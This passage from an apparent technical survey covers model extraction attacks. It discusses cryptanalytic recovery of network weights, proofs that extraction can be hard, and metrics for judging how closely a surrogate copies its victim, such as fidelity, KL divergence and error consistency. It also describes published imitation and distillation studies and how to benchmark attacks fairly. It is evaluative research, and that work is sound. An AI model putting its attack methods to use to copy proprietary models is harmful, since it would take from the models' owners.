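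Their victim network had 935,370 parameters and 832 neurons in four hidden layers. In about a day of computing, they recovered most neurons' weights to at least 18 bits and got all the signs right. But they assumed perfect recovery of all earlier layers before attacking each new one. They also calculated some gradients directly from the network, and left out the time to sort the bends by neuron, which could have added weeks. The results are good evidence that each step can work, but the experiments weren't a complete attack by someone who sees only labels.

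"Polynomial time" means that the work grows as a fixed power of the network's size, rather than doubling with each added neuron or layer. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute that the attack runs in polynomial time on deep networks. The attacker has to observe each neuron switching on or off, but they found that some neurons in accurate trained networks are almost always on. The number of queries needed to observe certain neurons switching grew exponentially with the network's depth.

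Others regard always-active neurons as a minor problem. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found none in their trained networks, and Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues argue that the last layer can absorb the effect of such neurons. This argument applies to attackers who see raw outputs. Ito and colleagues show that when the attacker sees only labels, ignoring even one always-active neuron causes errors that stop the attack.

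In their own method, Ito and colleagues work out the effect of these neurons from the layers after them. The copy matches the victim as long as the neurons stay in their usual state, so it achieves functional equivalence with a tiny $\delta$ rather than a perfect match.

When the attacker sees only labels, an evaluator should also compare decisions rather than output values. Adding the same number to every logit, or multiplying every logit by the same positive number, changes no label, so the attacker cannot learn the original scale.

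Research on these attacks was moving quickly in 2026. *Normal Alignment* (2026) claims to recover every sign from labels in polynomial time, without trying all the combinations. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) addresses the complete label-only attack. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) drop the assumption that the attacker knows the architecture, the latter for the convolutional networks often used on images.

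### Three proofs that extraction can be hard

Jagielski and colleagues give three results that limit what any attack can guarantee. The first is that some networks require exponentially many queries. They prove this with a network that outputs zero everywhere except inside one small box. Three neurons are enough to check whether one input value lies in a narrow range, so $3k$ neurons can check $k$ values. If each value has $p$ possible ranges, there are $p^k$ possible boxes, and a query that returns zero rules out only one of them.

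Testing on random inputs would also fail to expose a bad copy of such a network. With $p = 256$ and $k = 10$, a copy that always outputs zero would almost certainly agree with the victim on a billion random inputs, even though it reproduces none of the victim's nonzero outputs.

The second result is that checking whether two networks compute the same function is NP-hard, even when both sets of weights are known. The proof uses the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target.

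Jagielski and colleagues show how to build a network that has one on-off input for each number in a list and gives a nonzero output only when the chosen numbers add up to a target. If the list is 3, 5 and 9 and the target is 14, the output is nonzero when only the inputs for 5 and 9 are on. If the target is 13, no combination works, so the network is equivalent to one that always outputs zero. An evaluator can check this by trying all eight combinations, but a list of 300 numbers has about $10^{90}$.

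An evaluator can still settle particular cases. If the weights match after alignment, the bound on the output error may be small enough to settle the question. The hard cases are pairs whose weights look different but whose outputs seem to agree.

The third result, from Das and colleagues, covers learning methods that use the data only through noisy averages, a broad class that includes ordinary training by gradient descent. For these methods, the number of examples needed to copy a deep network with random weights grows exponentially with the network's depth. The result does not cover attacks that choose individual inputs and solve equations.

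All three results concern networks with random weights or networks built to be hard to extract. They rule out an efficient attack that works on every network, so any efficient functionally equivalent attack must rely on some assumption about the victim. They don't show that ordinary trained networks are safe, and the attacks above recovered several. Success on small trained networks also doesn't mean that larger ones will be easy to extract, since the almost-always-active neurons that Ito and colleagues describe arose in normal training.

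### How far these networks are from language models

The smallest LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, is about 7,500 times larger than the victim in the label-only experiments and 280,000 times larger than the biggest network in Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues' complete attacks. The one-hidden-layer attack on 100,480 parameters used about 30 queries per parameter, and the attacks on eight-layer networks used about 40,000 per parameter. At those rates, extracting a 7-billion-parameter model would take between 200 billion and 300 trillion queries. This range gives only a rough sense of scale, since nobody has shown that the methods would work on such a model, however many queries they used.

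The structure of language models is a bigger obstacle than their size. Most of these attacks assume fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives all the previous layer's outputs. Canales-Martínez and colleagues also exclude skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer and are used throughout language models. Language models also have attention layers, which combine information from different tokens in ways that a ReLU network doesn't.

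Many language models also use smooth functions instead of ReLUs. Smooth functions have no sharp bends and therefore no critical points for the attacker to find, so both Canales-Martínez and colleagues and Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov say their attacks would fail. Later work has reduced this limitation. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) extends the approach to PReLUs, which scale negative inputs instead of setting them to zero but still have a bend. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) also lists new attacks on networks with "non-linear activations", a broader category than ReLU-like functions. The same paper says that label-only attacks on convolutional networks with max pooling, a common way to shrink an image between layers, are an open problem.

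Finding critical points also requires access that a language model's customers don't have. The attacker has to change the input by tiny amounts and usually needs raw outputs with 64-bit precision, but a customer can only replace one token with another and often gets back only text. The attack that recovers a language model's output layer avoids most of these difficulties because it works with ordinary prompts and doesn't need critical points.

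## Scoring agreement with the victim and accuracy on the task

Comparing weights makes sense only when the surrogate and victim have similar architectures, and most attackers train a surrogate of a different size or design. Evaluators therefore usually judge a surrogate by how closely its outputs match the victim's (fidelity) or how often they are correct (task accuracy). Either score can be high even when the surrogate has copied almost nothing from the victim.

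### Comparing labels and probabilities

The simplest fidelity score is label agreement, the share of test inputs to which the victim and the extracted model assign the same label. If they agree on 950 of 1,000 inputs, the true rate for inputs of that kind probably lies between 93.6 and 96.4 percent, so a one-point difference between two attacks may be due to chance.

Label agreement doesn't measure how confident the models are. Suppose a victim gives an email a 60 percent probability of being spam, and the surrogate gives it 90 percent. Both label it spam, so they count as agreeing despite the 30-point gap. If the probabilities were 51 and 49 percent, the models would count as disagreeing because their labels would differ.

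The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities themselves. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), a study of how closely distilled models match their teachers, uses it alongside label agreement. For one input $x$ with possible outputs $j$,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_V \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_j p_V(j \mid x)\,\ln\frac{p_V(j \mid x)}{p_S(j \mid x)}$$

This measure is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. It is 0.31 for the first email and 0.0008 for the second, which reflects the real differences better than the labels do. The evaluator averages it over the test inputs.

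Swapping the two models changes the divergence, from 0.31 to 0.23 for the first email, so anyone reporting it has to state which model comes first. The divergence is also infinite if the surrogate assigns zero probability to an output that has nonzero probability under the victim, and a few inputs with very large divergences can dominate the average.

The main practical obstacle is getting the victim's probabilities. Many commercial interfaces return none, and the top five log probabilities don't show how the victim divides the remaining probability among thousands of other tokens. An exact figure for a commercial language model therefore usually requires the owner's help.

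### Cross-perplexity

Two language models rarely write the same reply word for word. In their survey of attacks on language models, Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest comparing cross-perplexity, which looks at the models' predictions for each next token. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024), a paper on detecting machine-written text, defines its logarithm as the average cross-entropy between two models' predictions. With the victim's predictions first, the formula for a text $s$ of $T$ tokens is

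$$\ln \text{X-PPL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_V(v \mid s_{<t})\,\ln p_S(v \mid s_{<t})$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The score is low when the surrogate gives high probability to the tokens that the victim favours.

A lower score doesn't always mean a better copy, because cross-entropy includes the victim's own uncertainty:

$$\text{cross-entropy} = \text{victim's entropy} + D_{\text{KL}}(p_V \,\|\, p_S)$$

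Cross-perplexity can give a worse copy a better (lower) score because it also depends on the entropy of the victim's predictions. If the victim gives two tokens a probability of 50 percent each, a perfect surrogate has a cross-perplexity of 2. If the victim gives them 99 and 1 percent and the surrogate gives them 90 and 10, the cross-perplexity is only 1.14. Subtracting the victim's entropy from the log of the cross-perplexity removes this effect and leaves the KL divergence.

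The calculation also requires both models to use the same vocabulary, since it pairs their probabilities token by token. Vocabulary also affects ordinary perplexity, so *Low-Resource Language Modelling of South African Languages* (2021) warns against comparing it directly between models with different vocabularies, and instead measures bits per character, which divides by the number of characters in the text.

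An evaluator who has only the victim's text can calculate the surrogate's perplexity on the victim's replies. If the victim samples its replies in proportion to its probabilities, the logarithm of this perplexity estimates the cross-entropy between the victim and the surrogate. The evaluator doesn't know the victim's entropy, so they can't tell how far the perplexity is from the best possible value. Comparing the surrogate's perplexity on the same replies before and after the attack shows whether it moved closer to the victim.

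### Comparing replies as text

Text similarity measures need no probabilities at all. *BERTScore* (2019) introduced one of the most common, originally for comparing generated text with a reference written by people. A BERT-type model turns each token in both replies into a vector that depends on its context. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between token $i$ of the surrogate's reply, which has $m$ tokens, and token $j$ of the victim's, which has $n$. Then

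$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j s_{ij}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_i s_{ij}, \qquad F_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision, $P$, falls when the surrogate adds material that the victim's reply lacks, and recall, $R$, falls when the surrogate leaves something out. Suppose the victim replies "Take ibuprofen daily" and the surrogate replies "Take ibuprofen". If the two shared words have similarities of 0.95 and 0.97, and the best match for "daily" has a similarity of 0.45, then precision is 0.96, recall is 0.79 and the combined score is 0.87.

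A BERTScore depends on the model that produces the vectors, so scores from different configurations are not comparable. "BERTScore: Evaluating Text Generation with BERT" reports that no configuration was clearly best and that the multilingual version was less stable for languages with little training data.

A more serious problem for judging extraction is that similar replies can differ in a crucial detail. "Take 5 mg daily" and "Take 50 mg daily" differ only in the number, so they would probably score high on text similarity, even though following the wrong one could harm a patient. An evaluator should use text similarity to compare wording and subject matter, and check facts separately.

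A similarity score also needs a lower and an upper reference point. The lower one is the surrogate's score before the attack. To get the upper one, the evaluator can ask the victim the same questions twice and compare the two sets of replies, since a surrogate can hardly be expected to match the victim's random choices of wording.

The victim's rate of agreement with itself is only an approximate upper reference point. If a victim answers "yes" to a question 80 percent of the time and "no" otherwise, two of its answers match with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. A surrogate that always answers "yes" matches the victim 80 percent of the time, which is more often than the victim matches itself, even though the surrogate has not copied the victim's uncertainty.

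### The inputs behind a fidelity score

A fidelity score has no meaning without the inputs that produced it. In an experiment by Jagielski and colleagues with small pictures of clothing, the same surrogates agreed with the victim on 93.4 percent of ordinary test images, 67.1 percent of adversarial examples (test images altered to mislead the victim), and 60.2 percent of images of random static.

A surrogate's fidelity score depends on the mix of test inputs, even when they are all ordinary. Suppose a victim model filters photographs and labels 90 percent of a test set "harmless". A surrogate that labels every photograph "harmless" has 90 percent fidelity on that set, but 50 percent on a set divided equally between the victim's two labels. Reporting agreement separately for each of the victim's labels reveals the problem, because the surrogate scores 100 percent on "harmless" and 0 percent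 on the other label.

The test inputs should also exclude anything the attacker sent to the victim. A surrogate can memorise the replies it trained on, so its agreement with the victim on those inputs is weak evidence of how often the two would agree on new ones.

### Two surrogates on 1,000 questions

Fidelity and task accuracy can rank two surrogates in opposite orders. Suppose a victim answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. Each time a surrogate disagrees with the victim, it either corrects one of the victim's 100 errors or misses one of the 900 questions the victim got right.

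| | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that differ from the victim's | 50 | 120 |
| Victim's errors that the surrogate corrects | 20 | 80 |
| New errors that the surrogate makes | 30 | 40 |
| Fidelity | 95% | 88% |
| Correct answers | 900 + 20 − 30 = 890 | 900 + 80 − 40 = 940 |
| Task accuracy | 89% | 94% |

Surrogate A repeats 80 of the victim's 100 errors, while surrogate B repeats only 20. A is therefore the closer copy and would suit reconnaissance, although B is more accurate on the task and would suit theft.

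Part of this agreement would exist without any copying, because two accurate models often give the same correct answer. If the victim and surrogate have accuracies $a_V$ and $a_S$ and make their errors independently, the agreement expected on yes-or-no questions is

$$E = a_V a_S + (1-a_V)(1-a_S)$$

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong. For surrogate A, the sum is $0.9 \times 0.89 + 0.1 \times 0.11 = 0.812$, or about 81 percent. For B, it is $0.9 \times 0.94 + 0.1 \times 0.06 = 0.852$, or about 85 percent.

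A's fidelity is almost 14 points above the level expected from independent errors, while B's is less than 3 points above it. B's fidelity of 88 percent is therefore weak evidence that it copied the victim.

Several measures of agreement express this as a share of the largest possible excess:

$$\kappa = \frac{F - E}{1 - E}$$

The measure is called error consistency when $E$ is calculated from the two accuracies, as it is here. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for complete agreement. Surrogate A scores 0.73 and B scores 0.19.

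When the victim is very accurate, fidelity adds little information beyond accuracy. A surrogate that agrees with a correct answer is also correct, so the two scores can differ only because of questions that the victim gets wrong. The gap between a surrogate's fidelity and its accuracy can therefore never exceed the victim's error rate. In Jagielski and colleagues' experiment on house-number photographs, the victim was 97.36 percent accurate, and their best surrogate had nearly the same accuracy (97.07 percent) and fidelity (97.61 percent). Agreement on the victim's errors would be much stronger evidence of copying.

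### Why unrelated models share mistakes

Assuming that errors are independent sets the baseline too low, because some questions are hard for every model. Surrogate B repeats 20 of the victim's 100 errors, but would repeat only 6 if errors were independent. Before treating that difference as a sign of copying, an evaluator should find out how many of the victim's errors unrelated models repeat. If unrelated models of similar accuracy usually repeat between 15 and 25, B's result is ordinary, though A's 80 would still need an explanation.

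*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares hundreds of models on multiple-choice tests and finds that they often choose the same wrong answer. More accurate models made more similar errors, so this overlap may grow as models improve. Some of the overlap had an obvious cause, as with two related Llama models, one of which can also read images. They gave the same answer on 97 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

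A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22 percent of the test. The researchers knew of no publicly stated direct relationship between the two. A match that close can't plausibly be chance, but the figure alone isn't enough to tell whether the cause was copying, an undisclosed common origin or a fault in the test records.

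Faulty questions can also create agreement. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 37 language models on MMLU-Pro, a test of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. On 160 of the questions, all 37 models gave answers marked wrong. On one of these, every model chose the same answer, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did. The paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test. An evaluator looking for shared errors should therefore check the answer key first, because models that agree on a correct answer marked as wrong have not shared a mistake.

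Some corrections for chance agreement don't account for the models' accuracy. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, estimates chance agreement from how often each model uses each answer. In a six-question example from *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025), two models both answer five questions correctly and give different wrong answers to the sixth. Their kappa is 0.71, even though they share no mistakes.

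CAPA, from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), takes accuracy into account. It extends error consistency by using the probability each model assigns to every option, so it can reflect how close two models were to giving the same answer. Needing these probabilities makes CAPA hard to use on a service that returns only text.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a newer measure that considers only questions that at least one of two models gets wrong, and counts how often both give the same wrong answer. The measure uses other models' wrong answers to estimate how often a match would occur by chance on each question, so a match counts for little if most models choose that wrong answer and for much more if few do. It provides better evidence of copying than CAPA, which also counts matching correct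 answers.

Shared mistakes are also more informative when a question has many possible wrong answers. Two models that both get a yes-or-no question wrong must give the same answer, but with ten options they could each choose any of nine wrong answers.

The most direct control trains a second surrogate. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* compares a student distilled from the teacher in question with another student distilled in exactly the same way from an independent teacher. Applied to extraction, the evaluator trains surrogate $S$ on the victim's replies and surrogate $S'$ on another model's replies to the same queries, then calculates

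$$F(V, S) - F(V, S')$$

If both surrogates agree with the victim equally often, the training made them better at the task without making $S$ resemble this particular victim.

Jagielski and colleagues' attack on the classifier trained on Instagram images allows a similar comparison. A model trained on a tenth of a public image collection, using the collection's own labels, agreed with the victim 85.0 percent of the time, on a loose measure that considers a model's five best guesses. Training on the victim's probabilities instead of the labels raised this to 86.4 percent. With the whole collection, the figures were 95.1 and 96.2 percent. Most of the agreement that a reader might mistake for successful copying was therefore achieved without the victim's output.

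### The starting score and the share of the gap closed

Task accuracy needs a baseline too, and the usual one is the starting score. The share of the gap closed, as in the QEDKS results, is

$$G = \frac{\text{final score} - \text{starting score}}{\text{victim's score} - \text{starting score}}$$

If both surrogates in the 1,000-question example had started at 80 percent accuracy, A would have closed 90 percent of the gap to the victim and B would have closed 140 percent. A value over 100 percent is valid and means that the surrogate scored higher than the victim on that test. A negative value means that the attack lowered the surrogate's accuracy.

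*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) credits a ratio of the same form, "performance gap recovered", to 2023 work by Burns and colleagues on training strong models with labels from weaker ones. The ratio's lower reference point is the score of the weak model that supplies the labels, and its upper one is the score of a strong model trained on correct answers. These differ from the reference points used for extraction attacks, so the percentages aren't comparable.

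The share of the gap closed is unreliable when the gap between the untrained surrogate and the victim is small. In Liang and colleagues' TruthfulQA test, that gap was only 2.3 points, less than the variation between LoRD's runs. The formula gives 74 percent for LoRD, −43 percent for ordinary imitation, and 313 percent for the attack that used token probabilities.

If the victim and the untrained surrogate have the same score, the formula divides by zero. If the victim scores lower than the untrained surrogate, the sign reverses, so a surrogate that improves gets a negative result. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats the related ratio as invalid when the lower reference model outperforms the upper one, which is a sensible rule here too.

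The share of the gap closed can also mislead when surrogates start from different models. Against a victim that scores 80 percent, one surrogate might improve from 40 to 60 percent and another from 70 to 75. Both close half the gap, but the second is the more useful model, while the first gained four times as much accuracy. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reports that differences in this share between weak models gave no meaningful insight, and relies on test accuracy instead. An evaluator should always report the share alongside the victim's score and the surrogate's scores before and after training.

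The starting score may understate the base model's ability, because a model can know an answer and still fail a test by ignoring the requested format. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* reports that a strong model scored notably poorly before fine-tuning, which fits the paper's view that the model had abilities training had not yet brought out. If an attack mainly teaches the surrogate to follow the answer format, a low starting score makes the improvement look like copied ability. Including a few worked examples in the prompt when measuring the starting score reduces the problem. A stronger check is to fine-tune the same base model on an equal number of answers from another source, since that model also gets practice at the task.

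### The 2023 imitation study

In early 2023, several groups trained open models on ChatGPT's replies and reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by building such surrogates from GPT-2 and from LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" used two sets of training data. The broad set combined about 50,000 conversations with ChatGPT that users had shared online with tens of thousands of other ChatGPT replies. The targeted set had about 6,000 short factual questions and answers, which ChatGPT generated to resemble Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia.

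About 70 crowd workers compared the surrogates' replies with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which reply. They rated about 70 percent of the best surrogate's replies as equal or better, which would make the attack a success if judged on that figure alone.

The factual test gave a very different result. The last column shows the share of the gap closed, calculated from the published scores. ChatGPT scored 31.

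| Surrogate and training data | Starting score | Final score | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, broad | 17 | 10 | −50% |
| 7 billion parameters, targeted | 17 | 22 | 36% |
| 13 billion parameters, broad | 20 | 15 | −45% |
| 13 billion parameters, targeted | 20 | 27 | 64% |

The surrogates trained on broad data got worse at answering factual questions, while those trained on a much smaller set of similar questions improved considerably. Adding more broad data also did little or nothing to improve scores on tests of academic knowledge and programming, but using a larger base model steadily improved them.

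Gudibande and colleagues explain the conflict by separating style from content. They compared the surrogates' replies with ChatGPT's and used a second set of ChatGPT replies as a rough upper limit.

| Similarity to ChatGPT's reply | LLaMA before training | Surrogate with the most data | Second ChatGPT reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Includes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
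| Word overlap | 19.5 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

On these measures, the surrogate closed between 77 and 97 percent of the gap to the second ChatGPT reply. It had learned ChatGPT's style but not its factual accuracy. In one example, both models explained a machine-learning method in the same confident, well-organised way, but the surrogate's explanation was completely wrong. Crowd workers without expertise in a subject could easily miss such errors. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends when Gudibande and colleagues used it as a judge, so replacing human raters with a language model doesn't solve the problem.

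The surrogates also became less toxic and learned to decline some requests, as ChatGPT did. The attack therefore copied some of the behavior that alignment had added, but failed to copy facts that ChatGPT had mostly learned in pretraining.

Gudibande and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT may have seen some of the test questions in training, which would raise its score and widen the apparent gap. Another limit is that they used simple methods to collect data and train the surrogates. According to the description of the experiments, each prompt in the factual test also included three worked examples, but according to the results caption, none did. This discrepancy affects how to interpret the starting scores, because worked examples usually help an untrained model most.

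### DeepSeek-R1 and later evidence

Results from early 2025 indicate that imitation can transfer real ability, although the study's title suggests otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. The company also used about 800,000 samples generated with R1 to fine-tune smaller Qwen and Llama models. This was distillation rather than an attack because DeepSeek owned R1.

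The smaller models became strong at mathematics, but how the smallest compared with GPT-4o depended on the test. With 1.5 billion parameters, it solved 28.9 percent of the problems in AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition, while GPT-4o solved 9.3 percent. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 33.8 percent and GPT-4o scored 49.9 percent.

The main results compare the distilled models with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rather than with their own base models, so they don't show what share of the gap to R1 the distilled models closed. A more useful comparison is between the 32-billion-parameter distilled model and a Qwen model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning without R1's answers. The last column shows what share of the gap between that Qwen model and R1 the distilled model closed.

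| Test | Reinforcement learning only | Distilled from R1 | R1 | Share of distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% | 78% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% | 47% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% | 43% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% | 66% |

This is a strong baseline because the comparison model had its own training in reasoning. The result is good evidence that a large set of worked solutions can transfer much of a stronger model's performance on hard problems.

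The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The 2023 surrogates improved when their training data resembled the test, and R1's samples included many worked solutions to problems like the ones in these tests. DeepSeek also used much stronger base models, and Gudibande and colleagues had identified using a stronger base model as the best way to improve a surrogate. The general claim that imitation transfers only style no longer holds, but the 2023 finding about facts may, because these tests mostly measure reasoning.

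The DeepSeek results concern accuracy, and a surrogate can gain accuracy without becoming much more like its teacher. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds that distillation improved language models on reasoning tasks, but that a student's agreement with its teacher correlated only weakly, and not statistically significantly, with its performance. The paper measures agreement by comparing the replies for word overlap and similarity in meaning.

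*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a strong positive correlation between fidelity and the improvement from distillation. Its experiments measure fidelity by label agreement and use students with the same design as their teachers. These differences could explain the disagreement, since a student can give the same answer as its teacher but word the explanation differently. Even in these experiments, fidelity never reached 100 percent, so accuracy and fidelity need to be measured separately.

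### Matching the measure to the attacker's aim

For theft, the best measure is the surrogate's accuracy on the task the attacker wants it to do. The evaluator should report the surrogate's score before and after the attack, the victim's score, and the cost of the attack. They should also report the score the attacker could have reached with the same money but without the victim, for instance by paying for labels or training on a public dataset. Fidelity, or agreement with the victim, adds little here. Human ratings are useful if the attacker wants to sell a pleasant chatbot, but they can't replace a test of whether its answers are correct.

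For reconnaissance, fidelity matters most on the inputs the attacker plans to use. In *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked a commercial service that detects sexually explicit images. Their surrogate reached 95.1 percent fidelity after about 1,800 queries, which cost $2.16. Adversarial examples made with their surrogates were also better at fooling the victim than examples made with surrogates from earlier attacks.

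That second test is closer to what the attacker wants. An evaluator should measure how often an attack prepared on the surrogate succeeds against the victim and compare that rate with the rate for the same attack prepared on a model that was not trained on the victim's outputs.

Overall fidelity and task accuracy are poor measures of copying, because unrelated models can score well on both. The best evidence is agreement on the victim's unusual mistakes, measured on questions with many possible wrong answers and a checked answer key. The evaluator should compare the suspected surrogate with several unrelated models of similar accuracy and, where possible, with its own base model. A single wrong answer that only the victim and the suspected surrogate give is stronger evidence than hundreds of shared correct answers.

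## Running a fair comparison between attacks

Even with the right measure, two published scores may be weak evidence of which attack is better. If one paper reports a surrogate with 90 percent accuracy and another reports 80, the difference may come from the attacks, but it may also come from the victims, the surrogates' starting abilities, the queries or the tests. A fair comparison changes only the attack and holds these other factors fixed.

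### The steps in order

1. Fix the victim, including its version and the settings it uses to generate replies. Save the replies, so that attacks sending the same queries also train on the same answers.
2. Start every attack from the same surrogate, with the same architecture and weights.
3. Fix the pool of queries and the query budget. Count every request that reaches the victim, including failed requests and any that the attacker uses to tune the surrogate.
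4. Set the test inputs aside before the attack begins, and remove anything that matches them from the query pool.
5. Score the victim and the untrained surrogate on the tests.
6. Run the attacks, with equal effort spent on tuning each one, and report accuracy, fidelity and any other measure separately.
7. Repeat everything with several random seeds and report how much the results vary.

An attack that generates its own queries can't use a shared pool, but the evaluator should still fix the budget and state what the attacker started with, such as a list of topics or a few seed questions.

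The last step determines which differences are worth discussing. If an evaluator runs attacks $A$ and $B$ $n$ times each, and the scores have standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2}{n}}$$

If an evaluator runs two attacks five times each and both have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the difference between their mean scores is about 1.3 points, so a difference of less than about 3 points could easily be due to chance. The evaluator can't estimate this variation from one run of each attack.

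### What distorts published results

Few published attacks are comparable by these standards. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers. They argue that two attacks can be meaningfully compared only if the attackers have the same knowledge. They therefore sort attacks by the images the attacker has (the same kind as the victim's training data, similar, unrelated or none), by what the victim returns (labels, probabilities, or explanations and gradients), and by whether the surrogate has the victim's architecture. Of the 24 possible combinations, a quarter have no papers and none has more than 11.

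Many papers also leave out details that readers need to compare attacks fairly. Oliynyk and colleagues found that 29 of the 47 papers don't report whether the surrogate model started from random or pretrained weights.

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, measured how much such details matter. They trained three classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and attacked each in 180 ways. The table gives the accuracy of some surrogates of one victim, a classifier that returned only labels and was 93.6 percent accurate.

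| Surrogate | Attacker's images | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, random weights | CIFAR-10 | 50.4% | 79.6% | 90.5% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | CIFAR-10 | 82.3% | 92.0% | 95.3% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | CIFAR-10 | 79.4% | 91.9% | 96.7% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | CINIC-10 (similar photographs) | 71.3% | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | Generated by Stable Diffusion | 66.1% | 73.7% | 77.1% |

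With 1,000 queries, changing only the surrogate raised accuracy from 50 to 82 percent. The results don't show how much of the gain came from architecture, because SimpleNet started from random weights while both ResNets were pretrained on ImageNet, a large public image collection. Two papers that used different surrogates from this set without mentioning the pretraining could report accuracies 32 points apart for the same attack.

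A larger surrogate isn't reliably better. ResNet-34 did slightly worse than the smaller ResNet-18 with 1,000 queries and slightly better with 45,000. *SecurityNet* (2023), a study of attacks on public models, reports that larger surrogates did not help, contrary to earlier work.

The victim's accuracy also affects the surrogate's fidelity. A ResNet-18 trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 queries reached 91.7, 93.4 and 95.4 percent fidelity against victims that were 91.8, 93.6 and 97.1 percent accurate, respectively. Oliynyk and colleagues explain this by showing that surrogates copy correct answers much more easily than mistakes. Their ResNet-34 surrogate matched the victim in the table on 98.4 percent of the images the victim classified correctly, but on only 21.1 percent of those the victim misclassified.

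They conclude that a victim's accuracy limits the fidelity of its surrogates. This is a strong tendency rather than a strict limit, since one of their surrogates had 91.95 percent fidelity to a victim with 91.76 percent accuracy. Still, a paper that attacks a more accurate victim may report higher fidelity without having a better attack.

The same ResNet-34 surrogate was also three points more accurate than its victim, probably because the surrogate was pretrained and the victim started from random weights. A pretrained ResNet-34 trained on the correct labels reached 97.1 percent.

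### Counting queries and choosing tests

Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish the query budget from the number of queries an attack needs before its surrogate stops improving. Papers often don't report the second number. Testing each attack at several budgets gives an idea of both.

The number of queries can also change which attack looks better. In Oliynyk and colleagues' experiments, active learning, which uses the surrogate to pick the most informative images, raised the surrogate's accuracy from 73.7 to 78.5 percent with 10,000 generated images. With only 1,000, it raised accuracy against two victims and lowered it against the third. More queries didn't always help, even without active learning. Against the most accurate victim, a surrogate's accuracy fell from 72.0 percent with 5,000 generated images to 69.0 percent with 20,000.

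The query count also leaves out help that the attacker got elsewhere. One earlier "data-free" attack on CIFAR-10 classifiers reached 78.7 percent accuracy using 20 million queries and no real images. Oliynyk and colleagues came within 0.2 points of this with 45,000 queries. Papers also call their attack "data-free", but they made their images with Stable Diffusion, which was trained on real images, and wrote prompts for each of the ten classes.

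Testing a surrogate on the attacker's own data can greatly overstate or understate its accuracy. The surrogate trained on 1,000 generated images scored 94.6 percent on other generated images, but 66.1 percent on the real CIFAR-10 test. After 45,000 queries, the surrogate trained on CINIC-10 photographs scored 71.0 percent on the attacker's test and 89.4 percent on the CIFAR-10 test, because the CINIC-10 photographs are harder to classify. An evaluator should therefore choose the test inputs independently of the attacker's data.

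Papers often leave out one of the main measures as well. Of the 44 earlier attacks that Oliynyk and colleagues list, only 12 have both accuracy and fidelity scores. Some papers report transferability, the share of adversarial examples made with the surrogate that also fool the victim. These scores are hard to compare because larger changes to an image fool models more easily, and papers allow different amounts of change. Across the 12 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues compared, the largest change allowed ranged from 0.01 to 0.9.

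### Six attacks on the same Llama model

Liu and colleagues designed their benchmark, MEA-Bench, to compare attacks on language models under matched conditions. The victim was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and every surrogate started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each attack could send the victim 1,000 queries and received only text in return.

Four of the attacks sent the same 1,000 prompts and trained on the same saved replies:

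- SeqKD is plain supervised training on the victim's replies.
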